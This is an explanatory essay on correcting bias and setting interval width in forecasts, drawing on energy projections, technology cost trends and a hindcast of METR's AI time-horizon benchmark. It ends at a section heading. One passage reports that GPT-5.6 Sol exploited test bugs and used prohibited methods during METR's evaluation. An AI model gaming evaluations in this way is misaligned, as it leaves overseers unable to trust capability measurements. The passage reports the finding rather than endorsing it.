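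The errors were about equally common in both directions, so the problem was spread rather than bias. Forecasting over a shorter period didn't solve it. The EIA's 1987 projections for 1990 were somewhat more accurate than its 1983 projections, but their ranges were also narrower, and large misses relative to the range were just as common.

Even the inflated intervals may be too narrow, because Shlyakhter left out about a quarter of the cases. In those cases the error was more than 100 times the stated standard deviation, and he thought uncertainty about the model's inputs could not produce an error that large. But the EIA had never said that its ranges had a 68% chance of containing the outcome. The inflation factor therefore measures how far off a reader would be in treating those ranges as 68% intervals, and it may not apply to forecasters who intend their ranges to be read that way.

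### Building intervals from past errors

An *empirical prediction interval* takes its width from the errors of earlier forecasts, as Stoto's intervals for population did, so it doesn't need a stated range. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), Kaack, Apt and colleagues tested several versions on 18 quantities from the EIA's outlooks. They set the intervals with data up to 2002 and scored them on outlooks published from 2003 to 2014.

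Kaack and colleagues first collected past forecast errors separately for each horizon. They calculated relative error as the projection divided by the outcome, minus 1. For prices, which can double or halve, they used logarithms. They then used four methods to turn the errors into a distribution, which they placed around each new projection.

| Version | Source of the width | Centre | Quantities for which it did best |
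|---|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | Past errors as they were | Corrected for past bias | 2: coal production, residential energy use |
| Centred errors | Past errors minus their median | Reference case | 4: both measures of coal prices, electricity prices, total energy use |
| Normal curve from errors | Standard deviation of past errors | Reference case | 9, including electricity sales, oil production and natural gas prices |
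| Normal curve from history | Past changes in the quantity itself | Reference case | 3: both measures of oil prices, petroleum use |

The normal curve based on past errors ranked first or second for 14 of the 18 quantities. It also did significantly better than the EIA's own alternative scenarios, whose full range contained only 14% of the outcomes on average.

Correcting for past bias usually made the central projection worse. It helped for only two of the 18 quantities, coal production and residential energy use. A correction can fail because the direction of the error changes. The EIA's projections of coal prices were too high for many years and then too low for many years. The EIA also underestimated electricity sales in the 1990s and then failed to foresee that they would stop growing. Assuming no change from the latest figure beat the Reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities, although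 Kaack and colleagues note that the test period happened to suit that rule.

The evidence on bias is stronger than the evidence for how the three centred versions rank. Kaack and colleagues scored the versions with the continuous ranked probability score, which gives little weight to differences in width. They also had only 19 errors for the projections that reached furthest ahead, and these were not fully independent because successive outlooks often repeated the same mistake.

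Their preferred version is weaker when past errors were mostly in one direction, because a standard deviation leaves out the bias. Suppose past five-year projections were 6% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 8%, and the new projection is 4,000 units. The root-mean-square error is √(8² + 6²) = 10%. The table compares three 80% intervals, assuming errors are roughly normal.

| Approach | Centre | 80% interval |
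|---|---|---|
| Subtract the past bias | 3,774 | 3,441–4,178 |
| Keep the centre, use the standard deviation | 4,000 | 3,628–4,457 |
| Keep the centre, use the root-mean-square error | 4,000 | 3,546–4,588 |

The last interval, about 25% wider than the middle one, suits a forecaster who isn't sure whether the bias will continue.

### Solar power

Solar power is the strongest case for correcting a bias. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that standard energy-economy models have systematically underestimated the amount of renewable energy and overestimated its cost. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 data paper, cites recent studies in which many projections were still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

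Part of the error came from US tax credits for wind and solar. The credits had end dates, and the EIA's Reference case assumed they would expire, but Congress extended them several times. Fear of ridicule probably contributed too. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that much in a decade. An 80% fall over ten years is about 15% a year. If costs fall at that rate but an expert predicts 5% a year because it sounds more sensible, the forecast will show a fall of only about 40%, and the actual cost will be about a third of the forecast.

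A different group of experts might not have done better. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts' technology forecasts have often been seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside their ranges. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests whether simple models do better by checking both kinds of forecast against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The model forecasts were generated using only data available in earlier years.

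The models were based on either *Moore's law* or *Wright's law*. Under Moore's law, in this general sense, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Neither kind of model requires an expert to judge whether the result sounds plausible.

| | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| How often ranges contained the 2019 cost | Much less often | Much more often |
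| Distance of the median from the 2019 cost | Larger | Smaller |
| Usual direction of error | Too little progress | Too little progress |
| Width of ranges for 2030 | Generally narrower | Generally wider |

The experts' cost forecasts were centred too high and their ranges were too narrow. The models reduced both errors but didn't remove the bias. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so progress was faster than past rates implied. If so, part of the error came from one unexpected change that affected many forecasts at once. CMCC, an institute involved in the research, cautions in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the results come from one period and from technologies whose costs are correlated.

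Experts may still be useful if they assess the technology itself instead of predicting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts assess how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. The forecaster then uses the rate at which costs fell for similar technologies. When researchers checked this method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Costs for these technologies had already fallen, so the method still needs to be tested on forecasts made in advance.

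### Scenarios that aren't forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has faced years of criticism because its scenarios included far less solar power than the world went on to build. The agency replies that its scenarios aren't forecasts. Each describes what would follow from stated assumptions, including some about policy, and the agency doesn't claim that any is the most likely future. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) says much the same about its own projections.

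The reply is partly right. If a projection assumes that a tax credit will end and the credit continues, the gap between projection and outcome doesn't show that the modelling was wrong. But governments and investors need to know what is likely to happen, and many use the central scenario as their answer. For them, an assumption that keeps failing in the same direction causes bias, whatever the publisher calls the numbers. The reply also doesn't apply to a projection in which costs fall too slowly even under the policies it assumes.

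Other critics now say that the IEA errs in the opposite direction. In its 2025 outlook, the agency brought back a scenario based on current policies. RealClearWire's *Expert Study Shows Sanity Returning to Global Oil Forecasts* (2026), an opinion article, welcomes this but reports that two former energy officials still consider the agency's electric car figures too high and its oil demand figures therefore too low. The officials wrote for the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that has campaigned on the issue. Its *Energy Delusions* lists 23 assumptions behind the IEA's oil scenarios that it considers flawed. These complaints are mostly about future demand, so they can't be checked yet. If they are right, raising every clean technology forecast to correct for the solar errors would have made the electric car forecasts worse, as it would have for hydrogen and carbon capture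 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### When to subtract a past bias

Suppose earlier forecasts were too high by *b* on average, and the next one will be too high by *c* if nobody corrects it. Subtracting the past bias leaves an error of *c* − *b*. The correction helps only if that is closer to zero than *c* is, which means that

*c* > *b*/2

when *b* is positive. The new bias must be in the same direction as the old one and more than half as large. The table shows the result when past forecasts were 10 points too high.

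| Next error without correction | Next error after subtracting 10 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | Removes the error |
| +6 | −4 | Helps |
| +5 | −5 | No difference |
| 0 | −10 | Creates an error |
| −10 | −20 | Doubles the error |

A reversal is especially harmful because the correction adds to the new error. In the last row, the squared error is four times as large as it would have been without the correction. Subtracting the bias from coal price forecasts just before it changed direction would have had the same effect.

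A forecaster can't observe *c* in advance, but can judge in two ways whether it will resemble *b*. The simpler way is to calculate the correction from older forecasts and test it on newer ones, as Kaack and colleagues did. The other is to find the cause of the bias and check whether it is still present. A correction for solar projections makes sense while lawmakers keep extending tax credits and costs keep falling faster than modelers assume. If lawmakers let the credits end, the same correction could make the projections too high.

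Replacing the faulty assumption is often better than subtracting its average effect. Suppose a projection shows 100 gigawatts of new solar power if a tax credit expires and 160 if it continues. A forecaster who thinks an extension has an 80% chance would expect 148 gigawatts on average and give a range that includes both cases. When the law changes, the forecaster can update the probability instead of waiting years to learn from new errors that the old correction no longer works.

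AI forecasters can do the same with some of their errors. Todd could correct his misreading of low benchmark scores directly, whether or not AI progress stays fast. Raising a revenue forecast just because the last two were too low is harder to justify. Adding the past error to the next forecast helps only if the AI boom continues to exceed expectations by more than half as much as before.

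## Setting the width of an AI trend forecast from past errors

Many AI forecasts extend a straight line fitted to past progress on a logarithmic chart. Kaack and colleagues could set the width of an energy forecast from decades of old projections, but there are too few old AI forecasts for that. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derive a formula for how quickly the errors of a trend forecast should grow and check it on 53 technologies. AI forecasters can use this formula instead, and they need only the length of the record and the size of its past fluctuations.

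### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond use the logarithm of a technology's cost, but the method works the same way for the logarithm of its performance. Call this *y*. At each step, which could be a year or a quarter, *y* changes by a steady amount *μ*, called the *drift*, plus a random shock *n*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

In this model, called a *random walk with drift*, the shocks average zero, have a standard deviation of *K* and are independent of one another. The effect of a shock lasts, so a technology that jumps ahead of its trend stays ahead, and the next forecast starts from the new level. An ordinary regression instead assumes that the technology will return to the trend line after every deviation. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

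The forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* steps:

estimated drift = (*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋ₘ) / *m*

Only the first and last values matter, because everything in between cancels. To forecast *τ* steps ahead, she multiplies the estimated drift by *τ* and adds the result to the latest value. Her error is then

outcome − forecast = *τ* × (true drift − estimated drift) + (sum of the next *τ* shocks)

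The sum of *τ* independent shocks has a variance of *τK*². The estimated drift differs from the true drift by the average of the past *m* shocks, which has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Multiplying that error by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

error variance = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and the second from having the wrong slope. The slope's share of the total is *τ*/(*τ* + *m*), whatever the value of *K*. The table shows both terms for a forecaster with 12 quarters of data.

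| Horizon | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the wrong slope | Slope's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4*K*² | 1.3*K*² | 25% |
| 3 years | 12*K*² | 12*K*² | 50% |
| 10 years | 40*K*² | 133*K*² | 77% |

Only a longer record improves the estimate of the slope. Three years of weekly data give the same shares as three years of quarterly data, because the estimate depends only on the two ends of the record.

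### Why a wrong slope looks like bias

Suppose a capability's true growth rate is 0.5 doublings a quarter, with a *K* of 0.7. A forecaster who has 12 quarters of data will estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.7/√12, or about 0.2. If growth in those quarters happened to be somewhat low, she might estimate 0.3 doublings a quarter. Her forecasts will then be too low, on average, by 0.8 doublings after one year, 1.6 after two and 2.4 after three. Anyone scoring them would see misses in one direction that grew with the horizon, and would probably call her biased.

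But the forecaster was just as likely to have overestimated the slope, because of 12 lucky quarters, as to have underestimated it. She could not have known from her data which error she had made, so she could not have corrected it. She could only have allowed for it by widening the range of her forecast.

Farmer and Lafond could distinguish a wrong slope from bias because they had many technologies. If forecasters use the same method on dozens of technologies, some slopes will be too steep and others too shallow, and a bias in the method will show up in the average error. Repeated forecasts of one technology can't separate the two. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which uses nearly the same procedure, points out that the errors for a single technology are not independent. A forecaster may have dozens of scored forecasts of METR's time horizon that all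 use much the same slope.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

A *hindcast* tests a forecasting method by applying it to data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Farmer and Lafond fitted the drift and *K* to five yearly changes in a technology's cost, forecast every later year for which they had data, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead for the costs of products such as transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. They divided each error by the *K* estimated for that technology so that they could pool errors from volatile and stable technologies.

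The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond explain this by *autocorrelation*, meaning that good years tend to follow good years, so shocks build up faster than independent ones would. Assuming that 63% of each year's new shock carries over into the next year fits the errors well. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

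Correcting for autocorrelation makes a large difference to their forecast for solar panels. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the 33 years of data, the price had fallen by about 10% a year, with a *K* of 0.15 on the natural-log scale. Extending that trend gives a price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030. Without autocorrelation, the formula gives a chance of about 1% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With autocorrelation, the chance is 5%, and the 80% interval for the 2030 price is about $0.04 to $0.56 per watt.

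Two other results matter for AI. Longer records gave smaller errors, at least up to 16 years, the longest window Farmer and Lafond could test on a reasonable number of technologies. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. On average, *K* was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, with both measured in natural logarithms.

However, the pooled errors in this test may understate how often progress disappoints. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They chose which to drop by looking at each technology's whole record, which no forecaster could have done at the time. This probably removed some of the cases in which a promising trend stopped.

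### A hindcast of METR's time horizon

We can try the formula on AI, using the seven-month doubling trend that METR published in March 2025. The best model then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025. Its time horizon is 60 minutes in the estimates METR (2026) released in January, which use a larger set of tasks. If that horizon doubled every 207 days, it would double 1.3 times by 24 November 2025 and reach about 150 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out that day, and METR measured its time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. The forecast was too low by 1.1 doublings.

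We need *K* to judge whether that miss is large. The table includes only models released by February 2025 and compares each step with the 207-day trend.

| Step | Time horizon (minutes) | Quarters | Doublings expected | Doublings measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to November 2023 | 3.5 to 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| To GPT-4o, May 2024 | 3.6 to 5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
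| To Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 to 60 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.2 |

The variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time, so each squared difference has to be divided by the number of quarters. The average of the three results is 0.70, which makes *K* about 0.84 doublings for one quarter. Most of the average comes from the last step, so the estimate is fragile. The estimate also includes measurement error, which doesn't build up over time as real shocks do.

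Farmer and Lafond's link between how fast a technology improves and how volatile its progress is gives a second estimate of *K*, using no AI data for the fluctuations. For a technology that improves as fast as the time horizon, the estimate is 0.69. This is an extrapolation, because even the fastest-improving technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved more slowly than the time horizon.

The horizon is three quarters, and the slope comes from six years of data, or 24 quarters. The standard deviation of the error is therefore

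0.84 × √(3 + 3²/24) = 1.5 doublings.

The 80% interval therefore extends about 2 doublings each way, from 38 to 585 minutes. The result of 320 minutes falls inside it, at about the 76th percentile. With the second estimate of *K*, the interval is 49 to 457 minutes, which also contains the result.

The lower end of the forecast needs correcting because the best time horizon is a record and, unlike costs, can't get worse. About a fifth of the probability was below the existing record of 60 minutes, and the forecaster should read that fifth as the chance of little or no progress.

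A forecaster who relied on METR's uncertainty about the trend would have done much worse. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time on the older tasks was 162 to 223 days, which gives a range of only 140 to 193 minutes over the same nine months. METR explains that the interval measures how much the estimate would vary with a new set of tasks, and it was never meant to cover what future models might do.

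A later record, set by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, was also above the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 12 hours for that model. The same forecast, extended to the model's release date, has a median of 3.2 hours and an 80% interval reaching about 15 hours. Both outcomes are inside their 80% intervals but above the medians, as they would be if the forecast's slope were too shallow. The two results are far from independent, because anything that put Opus 4.5 above the trend also helped Opus 4.6.

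### Two years ahead

The choice of slope matters much more over two years. METR's January estimates give very different doubling times depending on where the data begin and which tasks METR used.

| Data from | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth in two years | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 197 days | 13 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 21 times | 131 days | 48 times |
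| 2024 | 109 days | 104 times | 89 days | 303 times |

Changing only the tasks nearly triples the projection in the last row. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. METR calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, so a practical choice is between four months and seven. Over two years, a four-month doubling time gives six doublings, or a 64-fold increase, while seven months gives 3.4 doublings, or about an 11-fold increase. With the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 as the starting point and a *K* of 0.84, the formula gives these ranges for February 2028.

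| Doubling time | Data behind the slope | Central forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 years | 130 hours | 12 to 1,500 hours |
| 4 months | 2 years | 770 hours | 40 to 15,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, one central forecast is a task of about three weeks, with an interval from a day or two to nine months. The other is a task of about four and a half months, with an interval from a week to more than seven years. The intervals mostly overlap, and each contains the other's central forecast. After two years, the central forecasts differ by 2.6 doublings, slightly less than one standard deviation of the seven-month forecast. People who disagree about the doubling time may therefore be disagreeing about a difference that both forecasts should already allow for.

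Two years of data also isn't enough to tell which slope is right. With eight quarters and a *K* of 0.84, the slope has a standard error of 0.3 doublings a quarter, and the two slopes differ by 0.32. If *K* were 0.5, they would differ by 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

These intervals look very wide, and they may be too wide if much of *K* is measurement error, but they also leave out autocorrelation. If shocks carried over from quarter to quarter as strongly as Farmer and Lafond found from year to year, the standard deviation of the seven-month forecast would be about a third larger.

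### Breaks in the trend

The formula assumes that the drift never changes. But Farmer and Lafond's data contained breaks in trends, and the pooled errors include the effects of those breaks, so a forecast based on those errors allows for breaks of ordinary size. A forecaster still has to decide how to treat an apparent break in the record.

A one-time jump and a new slope can look alike at first, but they lead to different forecasts. If a model is one doubling above the trend and growth then continues at the old rate, the forecast for two years later rises by one doubling. If the doubling time has instead fallen from seven months to four, the forecast rises by 2.6 doublings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that results from public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but he thinks results from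 the company's unreleased models rule that out.

A faster slope may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January estimates, puts recent growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which means training a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only as fast as total spending, so the analysis predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027. If this is right, a forecast that extends the recent slope will be accurate for a while and then too high.

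### When the measure runs out

Scoring a forecast requires a test that can still measure the outcome. METR (2026) reported in February that even its larger set of tasks was nearly saturated, and it now warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings.

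Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours" in spring 2026. The hindcast's interval extended past 20 hours by then, so nobody can tell whether the actual value fell inside it. Such scores also distort later estimates, because forecasters will underestimate the slope if they enter 16 hours as the actual value and will lose the newest data point if they leave the model out.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the tasks prohibited. The model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those attempts, and METR considers none of the figures reliable. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

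Even settled figures can change. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5 and none to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the miss in the hindcast would shrink from 1.1 doublings to about 0.8. A main author on the original time-horizon paper had already warned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

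METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. This raises the ceiling, but the January figures show that new tasks can have other effects too. A forecast for 2028 should therefore specify which tasks will be used to judge it, or be wider to allow for a change of tasks.

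### Pauses and feedback

Some causes of error would push progress mainly in one direction, and a symmetrical interval doesn't represent them well. A deliberate pause, for example, can only slow progress. Six months without progress would remove 1.5 doublings at the four-month pace and cut two years of growth from 64 times to about 23. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace, and Mowshowitz notes that AI companies could stop or be stopped. Past errors in forecasting the cost of plastics or transistors are a poor guide to how likely a pause is. Forecasters would do better to estimate that chance separately and add it to the lower tail.

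AI that speeds up AI research would lengthen the upper tail. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Two years would then bring 8.7 doublings instead of six, or growth of more than 400 times. This rule gives infinitely many doublings within 40 months, so it can't hold for long, but even modest feedback can take progress far above a straight line. METR prefers a straight line for its tracker because it fitted the data much better than this kind of curve, but that comparison used models released up to March 2025, before most of the reported acceleration.

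The best evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report in Spanish, says that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

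A four-month doubling time fitted to recent models already includes whatever help AI gave to the people who built them. To avoid counting that help twice, a forecaster who allows for AI speeding up progress in the upper tail should include only further acceleration.

### From a benchmark to a date

To turn the trend into an arrival date, a forecaster chooses the time horizon that the milestone requires and calculates

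months until arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

In early 2026, Kokotajlo put the time horizon required for an automated coder at one year, or 2,000 working hours. Reaching that from 12 hours takes 7.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026, this would take 30 months (until August 2028) if the horizon doubles every four months, or 52 months (until June 2030) if it doubles every seven.

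The requirement is a guess, and METR's past errors contain no information about it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that their models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. Extrapolating the benchmark trend gives time horizons 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay arrival by 20 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, in which case the delay would be longer.

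Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to 10 times faster. A forecaster who has already raised the required horizon for this reason would count part of the gap twice by adding all of it. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations from a general capability index, and he adjusted OpenAI's success rates himself.

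The tasks may matter more than the timing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are artificial because a computer can score every one and none involves working with other people. Witkin also objects that METR's human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In its November update, METR tested judgment more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

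If the milestone needs that kind of judgment, the benchmark could follow its trend exactly and the forecast arrival date could still be wrong by years. The forecast therefore needs a separate allowance for uncertainty about the required horizon. If that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 doublings, and the trend's error over the same period has a standard deviation of 2.7, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 2.7²), or about 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is more than a year.

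## Choosing between shifting a forecast and widening it

Forecasters who find that their past forecasts were too late can move the next one earlier, widen it, or do some of each. They can make that choice in four steps:

1. Choose a set of past forecasts that resembles the new one.
2. Check whether the errors had the same direction in different periods and for different quantities.
3. Subtract only the part of the error that did.
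4. Widen the forecast to allow for the rest.

### Which past forecasts to compare with

The first step, choosing which past forecasts to use for comparison, can decide the direction of the correction. Someone who compares a new date for human-level AI with the famous old ones will conclude that forecasters are too optimistic. Simon and Minsky were, and Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for around 2010. If they look instead at language-model benchmarks since 2021, they will conclude that forecasters are too pessimistic.

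A good comparison set matches the new forecast in subject, time horizon and forecaster. The subject matters a lot. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, and finds that its technical forecasts held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. A forecaster's good record on benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to trust their date for mass unemployment, which also depends on politics and the economy.

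The forecasts of one small community can look too early, too late or about right, depending on whose we include. Yudkowsky (2025) claims in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists in Oxford expected advanced AI much too late. Toby Ord replied with the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, in which eight people gave median dates for AGI of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that a couple of leading AI safety researchers were arguing for five-year timelines at the time, which proved too early.

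Forecasters can write down the rules for choosing a comparison set of past forecasts before calculating any errors, then repeat the calculation with a second reasonable set. If the average error has opposite signs in the two sets, they have no stable bias to subtract.

### How much of the past error to subtract

Suppose a forecaster expects an AI milestone in 15 years, with an 80% interval from 7.5 to 30 years. Her comparison set contains forecasts from three rounds, made in different years, and all the milestones have since arrived. On average, the milestones took 45% of the forecast time in the first round, 66% in the second and 100% in the third.

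Natural logarithms suit waiting times because they treat a wait half as long as forecast and a wait twice as long as errors of the same size. The three averages become −0.80, −0.42 and 0. Their mean is −0.41, so milestones typically took two thirds of the forecast time. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.40 between rounds, so part of the mean could be due to luck.

The best estimate of the lasting bias is a compromise between the record and the forecaster's initial guess of no bias, with each weighted by how precise it is. The share of the past error to subtract is

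share = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *ω*²/*k*)

where *k* is the number of separate rounds, *ω* is the standard deviation between rounds, and *τ* is the size of lasting bias that she would have thought typical before seeing the record. She has to judge *τ* for herself. If she sets it at 0.23, or about 25% either way, the share is

0.053 / (0.053 + 0.16/3) = 0.5.

She should therefore subtract half the past error, which moves her median from 15 years to 12. With the same *τ* and *ω*, she should subtract only a quarter of the error after one round and about three quarters after ten. Asking more questions within a round doesn't increase *k*.

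The formula treats the three rounds alike, but here the error shrank each round and had disappeared by the third. If forecasters have learned from their mistakes, even half the correction is too large.

### One forecast, three corrections

The forecaster also has a problem with width. The milestones in her comparison set scatter around their average error with a standard deviation of 1.0 on the log scale, while her stated interval implies only 0.54. She could respond in three ways:

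- *Shift:* subtract the whole past error and keep the stated width.
- *Widen:* keep the median and use the root-mean-square of the past errors, √(1.0² + 0.41²) = 1.08.
- *Both:* subtract half the error and widen for what remains, √(1.0² + 0.20²) = 1.02.

If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then

P(arrival within *t* years) = Φ(ln(*t*/median) / *σ*)

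where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For the widened forecast and three years, ln(3/15)/1.08 is −1.49, which gives 7%.

| | Median | 80% interval | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 years | 7.5–30 | 0.1% | 23% | 83% |
| Shift | 10 years | 5–20 | 1% | 50% | 95% |
| Widen | 15 years | 4–60 | 7% | 35% | 68% |
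| Both | 12 years | 3–45 | 8% | 42% | 76% |

The chance of arrival within three years depends mostly on the forecast's width. Moving the median five years earlier raises the chance only to 1%, while widening the forecast raises it to 7% and leaves the median unchanged. Suppose a government is considering an emergency plan that costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent if the milestone arrived within three years. The plan is worth its cost only if the chance is above 5%, so the government would reject it under the shifted forecast and adopt it under either wider forecast.

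Over a ten-year horizon, shifting the forecast has a larger effect than widening it. Over 25 years, the two corrections work in opposite directions, because widening also moves probability to very late dates.

### Ord's case for widening

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He starts from the disagreement among experts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to think that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see more clearly than they do, although such people should see more clearly about half the time.

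Ord's other evidence is that the experts' own forecasts are wide. Kokotajlo is famous for expecting AI soon, yet his distribution for AI that matches top human experts gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Ord also compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil of when nearly all remote jobs would be automated. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions had the same skewed shape and overlapped a lot. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's had moved earlier.

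This is a good argument against narrow forecasts, but it doesn't show how wide a forecast should be. Disagreement among experts can understate the uncertainty if they share an error, and the width of Kokotajlo's forecast is his opinion, and nobody has been able to score it.

Ord's own median date for transformative AI, by which he means AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, is 2038. He argues that a wide range of possible dates doesn't entitle a government to assume whichever one is convenient, just as a mayor can't ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He also argues that governments can't wait for the uncertainty to be resolved, because that will probably happen too late to prepare, and that they should do more to hedge against early arrival.

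People who already work on AI risk, however, may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. Ord thinks transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Ord, allows for a loss of up to 50%. Even then, a project with ten times the impact of a quicker alternative would be worth five times as much. Ord wants the community as a whole to cover each plausible period, with individuals specialising rather than each hedging.

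### Why early arrival may still deserve more work

Some readers of the essay accepted the broad forecast but still thought that most people should prepare for AI to arrive early. The value of preparing for a scenario depends on its probability and on how much difference the work would make if the scenario happened. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second factor *leverage*. It lists two common reasons for thinking leverage is higher if AI comes soon: fewer people are working on that scenario, and the risk that AI takes over is greater.

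Ord's one-in-five chance of AI arriving within five years makes later arrival four times as likely. Work aimed at early arrival is therefore the better choice if it would do more than four times as much good when AI arrives early as the alternative would when AI arrives late. It needs a smaller advantage if it would also be useful when AI arrives late.

In the interview, Ord agrees that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects the blanket advice to choose only projects that produce benefits within a year or two. This dispute is about what to do rather than when AI will arrive. A forecaster who moves the date earlier because early arrival would be more dangerous confuses the two questions, and a planner who then adds a safety margin will count the danger twice.

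### A wide range around the wrong centre

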